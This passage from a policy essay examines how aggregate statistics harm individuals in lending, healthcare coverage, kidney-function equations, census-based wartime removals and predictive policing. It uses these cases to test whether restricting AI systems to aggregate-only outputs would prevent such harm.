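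The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, objected that CompuCredit had not properly disclosed the scoring, but did not argue that judging people by where they spent money was itself illegal. CompuCredit settled in December 2008 without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to at least $114 million in redress, according to the FTC's *Subprime Credit Card Marketer to Provide at Least $114 Million Consumer Redress* (2008). That sum also covered other complaints, including hidden fees.

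### How an accurate average can hurt a reliable borrower

Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone uses a group's average to judge a member because they can't observe the individual well enough. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the idea in the early 1970s to explain hiring, and it applies equally well to lending.

In Phelps's model, an employer sees an imperfect test score for each applicant. A lender in the same position would combine an applicant's own score with the average for their group:

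estimate = r × own score + (1 − r) × group average

Here r measures how reliable the individual score is, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Suppose two applicants each score 80 out of 100 on their payment records, and both scores are accurate. One lives in a district with an average score of 75 and the other in a district with an average of 55. The lender requires an estimate of at least 70.

| Reliability of the individual score | Estimate, stronger district | Estimate, weaker district |
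|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | 79 | 75 |
| r = 0.5 | 77.5 | 67.5 |
| r = 0 | 75 | 55 |

With an r of 0.5, the lender refuses the second applicant although her record is identical to the first applicant's. The lender has not made a statistical mistake. In a district where the average is 55, people who score 80 have an average true reliability of 67.5, because many of them have had some luck. Luck did not raise her score, but the lender has no information that shows this.

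Better information about her would get her the loan, since both applicants pass when r is 0.8. An aggregate-only system withholds that information, because it can supply the district average of 55 but not her 80. If the officer has no other evidence, r is 0 and the officer can only treat her as an average resident of her district.

Arrow added that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling. If employers expect little from a group, its members have less reason to invest in skills that employers won't notice. In lending, someone whom every bank refuses can't build the repayment record that would prove the banks wrong.

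### Grading neighbourhoods

The best-known use of area averages in lending is a set of maps made by the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a US agency that refinanced about a million mortgages during the Depression. In the late 1930s, its staff and local property professionals graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities from A (green) to D (red). The grades reflected the age and condition of the housing, but also the race, ethnicity and income of the residents. The maps have become the standard example of redlining, the practice of denying people credit because of where they live.

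The red areas were already poorer, so simply comparing them with other areas can't show what effect the maps had. In 2021, Daniel Aaronson, Daniel Hartley and Bhashkar Mazumder compared homes on either side of HOLC boundaries. As a control, they used similar boundaries that HOLC had not drawn. They found that lower grades increased segregation and reduced home ownership, house values and rents in later decades. A comparison of cities just above and below the population cutoff for HOLC maps gave broadly similar results.

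Price Fishback and colleagues dispute that the maps had much effect on lending. HOLC had made most of its loans before it drew the maps, and it lent widely in Black neighbourhoods. From its opening in 1934, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured mortgages, excluded the poor urban areas where most Black city residents lived, and this pattern barely changed after HOLC drew its maps. In a separate study of ten northern cities, Fishback and other colleagues estimated that racial bias in drawing the maps explained at most 4 to 20% of the concentration of Black households in the lowest-graded zones. Most were there because earlier discrimination had pushed them into poor neighbourhoods.

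The timing of loans suggests that the HOLC maps were not the main cause of redlining. Aaronson's team may have measured some of the FHA's influence too, if the two agencies drew their lines in similar places. Which agency did more damage matters little for an aggregate-only restriction. The FHA judged neighbourhoods partly from block-level statistics collected by the census and relief programmes, so ordinary public aggregates affected who could get an insured mortgage.

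Credit bureaus now sell much finer area data. Equifax and Experian have offered average credit scores and debts for "ZIP+4" areas, postcodes that typically cover about ten households, often on one side of a street. Companies use the figures to choose which homes receive an offer or which advertisement a website visitor sees. Ten households would satisfy many of the minimum group sizes that statistical agencies use, but a marketer can still learn a lot about each household from the average if neighbours have similar finances.

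### When a group figure counts as a credit report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act is one reason this market exists. The law lets credit bureaus use individual files for marketing mainly to select people for firm offers of credit or insurance. In 2001, a federal appeals court upheld an FTC order that stopped the bureau Trans Union from selling other marketing lists based on those files. The bureaus treat area averages as outside the law because a "consumer report" under the Act has to concern an individual consumer.

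FTC staff wrote in 2011 that information which doesn't identify a specific consumer is not a consumer report, even if a lender uses it to decide who qualifies. The FTC rejected that statement in a 2016 report on big data. The report described a lender that sends an analytics firm an applicant's postcode, shopping habits and social media behaviour without her name. The firm then reports on the creditworthiness of people like her. The FTC said it would probably treat that group report as a consumer report, because the lender requested it to judge her.

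The loan officer did nearly the same thing when narrowing the group of borrowers to fit an applicant. But the Act generally doesn't cover a lender that analyses its own customers' data, so the officer's queries would probably fall outside it. An outside company that answered the same queries for the bank could be acting as a credit bureau, with duties to ensure accuracy and handle disputes.

In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, proposed a rule on data brokers that would have made this clearer. The proposal gave three options for treating data after a credit bureau had removed people's identities. Under the strictest, removing identities would not have affected whether the data was a consumer report. The others depended on whether someone could link the data back to a person, or on how a buyer used it. The CFPB withdrew the proposal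 in May 2025, so no binding rule supports the FTC's 2016 interpretation.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's highest court has dealt more directly with a company that said it only supplied information. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and uses that group's past behaviour to estimate how likely the person is to repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

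Under EU data protection law, a company may make a decision that is based solely on automated processing and seriously affects a person only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person is also entitled to safeguards. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that when SCHUFA produces a credit score, that is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

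The Court wanted borrowers to be able to get an explanation of their scores. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its score, and the lender could not have done so because it didn't know the method. The Court strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian customer who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to a clear account of how the company had actually used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

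The defence "we only supply statistics" is therefore weak if a developer's system produces a figure for one applicant and lenders nearly always follow it. The defence is stronger if the developer didn't prepare the figure with a particular person in mind. The table applies the FTC's and the Court's reasoning to three kinds of output, though neither has ruled on an aggregate-only AI system.

| What an outside developer supplies | Under the FTC's 2016 view | Under the SCHUFA judgment |
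|---|---|---|
| A fixed table of default rates by district | Probably not a consumer report | Probably not a decision, since it concerns no particular person |
| The default rate of people who match an applicant's details | Probably a consumer report | Unsettled, but it resembles a score if the lender draws strongly on it |
| A score for a named applicant | A consumer report | A decision, if the lender draws strongly on it |

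An aggregate-only system would usually fall in the second row. SCHUFA's score also described how a group of similar people had behaved, but SCHUFA attached it to a named person. With an aggregate-only system, the loan officer would make that link instead, and a court trying to close a gap might not give that difference much weight.

### Fair-lending law in late 2026

A lender that must fully explain its decisions may still be allowed to treat whole groups worse. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans lending discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and age. Regulators long applied it to disparate impact too, where a neutral-looking policy disadvantages a protected group without a good enough business reason. A rule that lowered credit limits in districts with high default rates could fail this test even if it didn't mention race.

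On 22 April 2026, the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The rule's effective date was 21 July.

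The same rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which now focuses on statements that show an intent to discriminate. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the plaintiffs' side, says the earlier version stopped lenders from choosing not to market to Black communities. A lender that uses area-level credit data to advertise only in streets with high average scores may leave out most of a city's Black residents without making any statement to them.

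Advocacy groups and private companies had sued over the rule by early June, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second case on 29 October. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the Act.

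Lenders still face other limits. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. States including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict rules of their own, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. Its underwriting model had used an aggregate, the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, which the attorney general said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. The US government publishes college default rates, and an aggregate-only restriction would not stop an AI system from repeating them.

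European law has kept the idea of indirect discrimination, and some authorities also object to lenders that judge people by group averages alone. In 2018 Finland's discrimination tribunal considered the case of a man who had been refused credit to buy building materials online. The lender had scored him on his sex, age, first language and place of residence, using other people's payment records, and had not examined his own finances. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal banned the practice and threatened the lender with a €100,000 fine if it continued.

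Since 20 November 2026, a new EU consumer credit directive has required member states to let borrowers who are assessed automatically ask for a human to step in, explain the assessment and review the decision. The EU's AI Act also classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Those duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

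### What lenders and borrowers would lose

Lenders have no repayment record for people who have never borrowed, so these people depend on group statistics to get a first loan. Without those statistics, a cautious lender would probably refuse first-time borrowers or charge them all a high price.

Group data can also widen access to credit. Upstart, an online lender, uses applicants' education and work history alongside their credit records. In 2019 the CFPB published results from the company showing that its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with average interest rates 16% lower for those it approved. The comparison tested the whole model, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from group averages. A year later, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, asked Upstart for quotes for hypothetical borrowers who differed only in their college.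 On a $30,000 loan over five years, a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University.

Banning a group figure can also raise prices for safe borrowers. Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of borrowers, with default rates of 2% and 10%, and loses the whole loan in each default. Ignoring its other costs, it breaks even on a one-year loan of €10,000 by charging the first group €204 in interest and the second €1,111. If the law forbids it to tell the groups apart, it must charge everyone about €638. The safer group then pays about three times as much, and some of its members may stop borrowing, which would push the price up further. The 90% of the riskier group who repay gain from the ban because they pay less to cover other members' defaults.

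The Federal Reserve warned Congress that banning the use of purchase data to manage credit risk could be costly because it could block better methods. Its own survey suggests the immediate cost would have been small, because issuers relied far more on late payments and cash advances. A 2009 US law also provides indirect evidence, though it limited card fees and interest rate rises rather than the use of group statistics. Jagtiani and others found that card limits then fell, relative to total debt, for people with weaker credit compared with those who had strong credit.

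A change in Chile better shows what happens when lenders lose information on individuals. In 2012 the government made credit bureaus stop reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people, about a fifth of adults. Andres Liberman and colleagues found that borrowers with clean records then looked riskier, because lenders could no longer tell them apart from people whose defaults had been removed. The effect was largest for poorer people with short credit histories. Those who looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less, those who looked safer borrowed 11.8% more, and total borrowing fell by 3.5%.

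An aggregate-only restriction would withhold good records as well as bad ones. If the bank's officers had no other way to see an existing customer's payments, a borrower who had never missed one would lose her best evidence that she repays her loans, while the officers would still see the high default rate in her district.

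## Healthcare: group averages in decisions about patients

A lender may know only which groups a first-time borrower belongs to, but a health insurer usually has evidence about the individual patient, including medical history, the doctor's recommendation and nurses' notes. Families suing UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, allege that it had all this evidence and still ended patients' care because of an estimate based on other people's records.

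The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the US public health programme for older people. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

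### What nH Predict estimates

The estimate came from nH Predict, a tool made by naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave hospital. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020. According to the families' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million.

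According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool estimates how many days the patient will spend in a skilled nursing facility, how much therapy they will have there, how much function they may regain, how much help they will need afterwards and whether they may have to go back to hospital. It also reports where similar patients went when they left the facility.

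That last item is already an aggregate. The length of stay would also pass an aggregate-only restriction if it were reworded as "patients like this one stayed 17 days on average", and an insurer could use it in the same way.

An average stay is a poor guide to when care should end. Suppose ten similar patients needed 9, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 18, 20, 25 and 32 days, an average of 17. If the insurer stopped paying for everyone at 17 days, four of the ten would lose 27 days of needed care between them. If it then added the shortened stays to its database, the average would drop to 14.3 days, and the next group of patients would seem to need less care.

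### How staff used the estimate

The complaint, citing reporting by the health news site STAT, alleges that naviHealth set targets to keep stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected, and that it disciplined or dismissed staff who strayed from the projections. For a patient with a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average of a whole caseload, an employee could let one patient stay longer, but only by shortening other stays.

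UnitedHealth denies these allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). In its February memorandum, the company says that nurses, therapists and other care coordinators can approve care but not deny it, and that a coordinator who can't tell whether Medicare's conditions are met passes the case to one of about 122 doctors. The company says that only these doctors deny coverage, and that they review each patient individually and do not rely on nH Predict.

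The memorandum says coordinators use nH Predict to help set the date of a patient's next review. At that review, the coordinator either extends the stay or refers the case to a doctor who can end coverage. A patient with a short predicted stay may therefore face that decision sooner, even if no doctor ever sees the estimate. The company says, however, that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement.

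### Denials, appeals and the "90% error rate"

In the complaint, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict had a 90% error rate. They base that rate on an allegation that patients win more than 90% of appeals. They make this allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something plaintiffs believe but cannot yet prove.

Even if the 90% figure is right, it isn't the tool's error rate, because patients with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but its footnote cites a study of different insurance, the plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. If both figures were correct for nH Predict, patients would appeal two of every 1,000 denials and win about 1.8 of those appeals, which would reveal very little about the other 998 denials.

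Potter cites better figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2023 insurers denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation, which is approval to pay for care before it is given. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials, or 384,000, and won more than 80% of the appeals. Insurers therefore reversed about one in ten of all denials, and about 2.8 million were never appealed. These figures cover every kind of care and every insurer, so they don't measure nH Predict either. But they do show that an appeals process can reverse most of the denials it reviews and still not reach most of the patients who might have a case.

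### The lawsuit in late 2026

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict ended anyone's coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because the Medicare Act overrides them, but let two contract claims continue, as Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports. Its plan documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The court still has to consider whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, but it will not decide whether each patient needed more care.

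On 9 March 2026, a judge at least partly granted the families' requests for more of the company's files in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

The case is still far from trial. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. These dates may have moved, because on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended the deadline for the families' experts and told both sides to propose changes to the rest of the schedule. The court also let UnitedHealth add a new defence, which *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) identifies as the filed-rate defence. This doctrine generally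 stops courts from questioning prices that a regulator has approved.

### Medicare's rule on individual circumstances

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has addressed the use of group data more directly. In April 2023 it issued a rule, which applies to coverage from January 2024, requiring insurers to consider each patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes when deciding whether care is necessary. CMS's comments on the rule, quoted by the law firm Reed Smith (2024), allow insurers to use an algorithm only if the decision reflects "the circumstances of the specific individual".

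The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (February 2024) explains how this rule applies to AI. An algorithm breaks the rule if it decides coverage from "a larger data set instead of the individual patient's medical history". In an example nearly identical to the one in the lawsuit, the memo says an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but can't end care because of that prediction alone. The insurer must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer need that level of care. If the patient appeals, the insurer has to prove that it was right to end care.

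The rule therefore lets the insurer consider a group estimate but requires someone to examine the patient's own condition before coverage ends. It would also apply to an aggregate-only system, because it governs the insurer's decision rather than the software's output.

There is little sign that enforcement has followed. The agency planned audits in 2024 of insurers that together served about 88% of Medicare Advantage members, with doctors checking a selection of denied requests. It can fine insurers or ban them from enrolling new members, but it does not appear to have publicly penalised any insurer for ending care because of a predicted length of stay. In April 2025 it left proposed further safeguards on AI out of its annual Medicare Advantage rule.

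Breaches of this kind are hard to detect because a denial letter that describes the patient's condition could look the same whether the doctor began with the patient or with the estimate. To tell the difference, an auditor would need the prediction, the review dates and any targets that staff had to meet, which the families are trying to obtain in court.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) examined UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana. Between 2019 and 2022, all three denied care after a hospital stay far more often than other care, and in 2022 Humana's denial rate for such care was 16 times its overall rate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. These figures predate the new rule.

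In July 2026 two senators wrote to the same three insurers about newer reports from the health department's inspector general. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* says these reports show insurers using prior authorisation to deny such care. According to the letter to UnitedHealthcare from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), the large insurers claim to have reduced the burden on patients. It is impossible to tell from high denial rates alone whether an algorithm or a doctor was responsible.

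### A multiplier for race in kidney tests

The two sides in the UnitedHealth case disagree about whether any decision was based on a group figure, but American kidney medicine openly used one to adjust Black patients' test results for more than a decade.

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove. A high level suggests poor kidney function. In the studies behind the standard equations for this estimate, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function. Researchers often attributed this to greater muscle mass, though the evidence was weak.

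In 2009 Andrew Levey and colleagues published the CKD-EPI equation, which turned this average difference into a multiplier. For a man with a high creatinine level, measured in milligrams per decilitre, the equation is:

estimate = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if he is Black

The result is in millilitres of blood filtered per minute, adjusted for body size. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7, the first three terms give about 18. If he is Black, the last term raises this to 18 × 1.159 = 20.9.

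In the United States, a patient who is not on dialysis can start gaining waiting time for a kidney transplant only once the result is 20 or below. The man with 18 qualifies, but a Black man with the same age and blood test does not. His unadjusted estimate would have to fall to 20 ÷ 1.159 = 17.3 before he qualified. If that estimate fell by two points a year, the multiplier would delay the start of his waiting time by about 16 months.

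The multiplier was an aggregate, like the weights in a credit scoring model. It was the same for a Black patient with very little muscle as for a Black bodybuilder, and it had no sensible value for someone with one Black parent.

### Replacing the equation and correcting the waiting list

In 2021, Lesley Inker and colleagues published a version of the equation that doesn't use race. They refitted the whole equation rather than deleting the multiplier, and the new equation gives both 50-year-old men an estimate of about 19. The team checked the old and new equations against direct measurements of kidney function. The table shows the median error for each group.

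| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new equation removes a rule that treated patients differently by race, but it underestimates kidney function in one group and overestimates it in the other. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, which depends less on muscle, made the estimates more accurate and narrowed the gap between the groups. This is better than choosing between two averages because it adds information about the patient.

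A lower estimate doesn't always help a patient either. US labels advise against metformin, a common diabetes drug, when the estimate is below 30. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 28 would have scored 32.5 with the old multiplier and could have taken the drug. That could have been a benefit or a danger, depending on how well the patient's kidneys actually worked.

The national transplant network banned race-based estimates for its waiting list in 2022. In January 2023 it gave hospitals a year to find Black patients on their lists who would have qualified earlier without the multiplier, and to apply for corrected waiting times. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 patients had been credited with an average of two more years of waiting time by mid-March. One of them, Jazmin Evans of Philadelphia, had joined the list in 2019 but should have been on it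 from 2015.

The network could make this correction because the equation was public and hospitals had kept old test results, so they could recalculate each patient's estimate. The correction came too late for patients who had died or become too ill for a transplant. An insurer would find it much harder to correct the effects of a predicted length of stay, because no test shows afterwards how many more days a patient needed.

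### Why medicine depends on averages

Doctors can't avoid applying group results to individuals, because most of what they know about treatments comes from groups. A drug's effect on a patient is the difference between what would happen with the drug and what would happen without it, but nobody can observe both. A randomised trial gives the drug to some people and not to others, and the difference between the two groups' results estimates the drug's average effect across everyone in the trial. A guideline then recommends the drug to patients who resemble the trial participants.

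For most patients this is a good bet, and a doctor who refused to make it would have little basis for prescribing anything. But a good average can include people whom the drug harms. Suppose that in a trial 20% of untreated patients die, compared with 15% of treated patients. The drug seems to save five lives per 100 patients. Now suppose that one patient in five has a marker in their blood that affects how they respond:

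| Patients | Share of the trial | Die without the drug | Die with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the marker | 80% | 20% | 12% |
| With the marker | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| Everyone | 100% | 20% | 15% |

A doctor who knows only the bottom row would give the drug to everyone. That is better than giving it to nobody, but it raises the risk of death for patients with the marker by seven percentage points. A doctor who tests for the marker can treat only the other 80% and lower the overall death rate to 13.6%.

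If nobody knows about the marker, researchers can't tell from the trial's totals how many people the drug kills. Death rates of 20% without the drug and 15% with it could mean that the drug saves five patients in every 100 and kills none. They could also mean that it saves 20 who would have died and kills 15 who would have lived. The second case is extreme and probably rare in practice, but larger trials would not rule it out, because they only measure the same two rates more precisely.

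One marker that matters in prescribing is the gene variant HLA-B*57:01. The HIV drug abacavir works well for most patients but causes a dangerous allergic reaction in some, nearly all of whom carry the variant. In 2008 Simon Mallal and colleagues published a trial of 1,956 patients in which doctors tested half of them for the variant before prescribing and withheld the drug from carriers. Skin tests later confirmed reactions in none of the patients in that half, compared with 2.7% of those in the other half.

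### When a patient's own evidence should override the average

The gene test is also based on group data, since researchers discovered the risk by comparing patients. It is a good use of an average because the doctor has a reason to look for evidence about this patient and can change the treatment based on the result.

A doctor's hunch is not a good enough reason to set an average aside. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about people's health or behaviour with predictions from a formula. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts clearly did better in only a small minority of studies. Doctors should depart from a good average when they have specific evidence that it doesn't fit the patient, such as a gene test or a wound that hasn't healed, and they should record that evidence so that others can check it.

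Someone also has to be responsible for checking the individual patient. Laboratories calculated the kidney estimate automatically, so a doctor who saw 20.9 had little reason to question it, even though more direct tests of kidney function existed. Medicare's rule requires insurers to reassess the patient before they end care. But if staff had to keep stays within 1% of a prediction, as the families allege, they would have had a reason to ignore evidence that a patient needed a longer stay.

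An aggregate-only restriction hinders checks for the HLA-B*57:01 variant, because an AI system under it could not warn a doctor that a patient's chart shows the variant.

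## Harm to groups without any individual output

In the credit and healthcare cases, a group figure did harm only after someone applied it to an individual borrower or patient. A government that acts against everyone in a group can skip that step. It needs to know roughly how many members there are and where they live, and it can plan from those totals without knowing anyone's name.

### Census tables and the removal of Japanese Americans

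Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Census Bureau published the first of several special reports on people of Japanese ancestry, based on the race question in the 1940 census. According to *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), the Bureau gave West Coast military authorities counts for each census tract, an area of a few thousand people, in January 1942. In late February it sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior technical staff, to San Francisco to help with the removal of Japanese Americans. It also supplied maps showing how many of them lived on each block.

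The government eventually held some 120,000 people in camps, according to LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*. In a report quoted in *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, the War Department called the 1940 census the "most important single source of information" before the evacuation.

Totals were useful because the removal orders covered everyone of Japanese ancestry. The Army divided the coast into 108 areas with roughly 1,000 Japanese Americans in each, then told all of them to report for removal. To draw the boundaries and arrange trains and barracks, planners needed to know how many Japanese Americans lived in each place, but they didn't need facts about any particular resident. This is a clear counterexample to the premise that harming a person requires an output about that person.

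The usual protections for tables would have made little difference. A minimum group size would have removed the blocks with one or two Japanese American residents but left the blocks with 40, which matter more to an army. Laplace noise with an ε of 1 would typically have changed a count of 40 by 1.4.

Seltzer and Anderson call such figures "mesodata", meaning statistics for areas small enough to guide local action. Confidentiality laws mostly protect individual records, not mesodata. The 1929 census law went further. It banned publications that identified a person, which the tables did not do, but Anderson and Seltzer point out in *Discussion* that it also forbade using census information to the detriment of the people it concerned. On a plain reading, the Army's use of the tables violated that clause. Congress did not suspend the census confidentiality rules until late March 1942, after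 the tract counts had gone out. Seltzer and Anderson report general agreement that the Bureau violated the "spirit, if not the letter" of its promises.

The Bureau apologised in 2000 for sharing aggregates but maintained that it had never released names. In 2007 Anderson and Seltzer found memos showing that it had. According to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*, the Treasury Secretary asked in August 1943 for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area, and the Bureau supplied them within seven days. Wartime law allowed this. Because the Bureau responded so quickly, Seltzer suspects that it had released names before, but the memos show no releases for other parts of the country. The Bureau's documented help with the 1942 removals therefore consisted of aggregates and staff, not lists of names.

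The removals would probably have gone ahead without the census. A federal commission later blamed them on race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership. The director of the FBI had argued at the time that security did not justify mass evacuation. Seltzer and Anderson claim only that withholding data makes an abuse less efficient, which may still save lives.

Other cases suggest that individual records can do even more damage than aggregates. The Netherlands had a population register that followed each person "from cradle to grave", and in 1941 its head adapted it to list Jews and Roma. About 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40% of Jews in Belgium and 25% in France. Jewish refugees in the Netherlands, many of whom had avoided registering, died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews. The countries differed in other ways too, but the comparison with refugees within the Netherlands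 is a good argument for keeping individual records out of reach, as an aggregate-only restriction does.

### Tables on Arab Americans

In 2002 and 2003 the Census Bureau made two tables on Arab Americans for US customs and border officials. One listed places with at least 10,000 residents, of whom at least 1,000 reported Arab ancestry. The other ran to more than a thousand pages and gave counts by ZIP code, split into groups such as Egyptian, Iraqi and Syrian. EPIC, a privacy organisation, obtained the documents in July 2004 and describes both tables in *Freedom of Information Documents on the Census*.

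A border official said the census tables would help to choose languages for airport signs about declaring currency. El-Badry and Swanson (2007), in *Providing census tabulations to government security agencies in the United States*, doubted this because the tables covered cities without airports and 98% of Arab Americans spoke fluent English. But nobody has shown that the agency used the tables against anyone. El-Badry and Swanson worried mainly that people would stop trusting the census and not answer it, but they did not measure this effect.

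The Bureau had broken no law. Its director said the official could have made the same tables on the Bureau's public website but hadn't known how. Still, the Bureau announced in August 2004 that senior officials would have to approve any tables on ethnic groups and other sensitive populations that it produced for law enforcement or intelligence agencies. The border agency also changed its rules for requesting sensitive data.

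Such a policy works only if a person receives the request. In April 2004 a Census analyst emailed the border agency to ask what it was doing with the ZIP code figures, because the analyst's superiors wanted to know. With an AI system that turns plain-English requests into census tables, the official would not have needed an analyst, and nobody would have asked how the figures were being used.

### Crime forecasts and the EU ban

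Police also act on aggregates when commanders send patrols to places where software forecasts that crime is likely. The EU's AI Act treats these forecasts differently from predictions about people. Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

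Under the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, police may not use a system that predicts terrorism solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Building a profile from past offenders and applying it to a specific person can also fall under the AI Act's ban. But a system that scores parts of a city by their past crime rates, to help police decide where to patrol, is in principle outside the ban because it assesses no specific person. If the system then uses an area's score to assess someone who lives there, it counts as person-based.

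This is almost the same distinction that an aggregate-only restriction makes, and it leaves the same gap. The software can mark a street as high-risk, and an officer can then treat the people on it with more suspicion. US law gives that label some weight. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court held that police could stop a man because he was in a high-crime area and had run from them, although being there would not have been enough by itself.

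Fair Trials' *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems* criticises the exclusion of area forecasts from the ban. Fair Trials, a criminal justice group, had led a campaign for a full ban, but the amendments that the European Parliament approved in June 2026 did not include one. The bans they added to Article 5 concern AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people made without their consent, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*.

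The amendments also gave stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 to comply, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. That category includes police tools that assess people but are not banned. Forecasts only about places seem to fall outside the category too, because its entry on predicting crime refers to the risk of a person offending. About a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement of Article 5, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

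### How patrols produce their own evidence

Suppose that drug dealers commit 1,100 offences a month in North district and 1,000 in South. Nobody reports the offences, so police record only what their patrols find. On each shift, a patrol finds an average of one in every thousand of its district's monthly offences, or 1.1 in North and 1 in South. The police have 100 shifts a month. They split these equally in the first month, then divide each later month's shifts in proportion to the offences recorded the month before.

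| Month | Shifts in North | Shifts in South | Recorded in North | Recorded in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| 2 | 52 | 48 | 58 | 48 |
| 13 | 76 | 24 | 83 | 24 |
| 25 | 91 | 9 | 100 | 9 |

After two years, the police have recorded about 11 times as much dealing in North as in South, although North has only 10% more. A deal in North is ten times as likely to lead to a recorded offence as the same deal in South, and North's other residents live with ten times as many patrols. The police have used only monthly totals. If both districts had the same amount of dealing, the gap would not grow, but any initial imbalance would persist.

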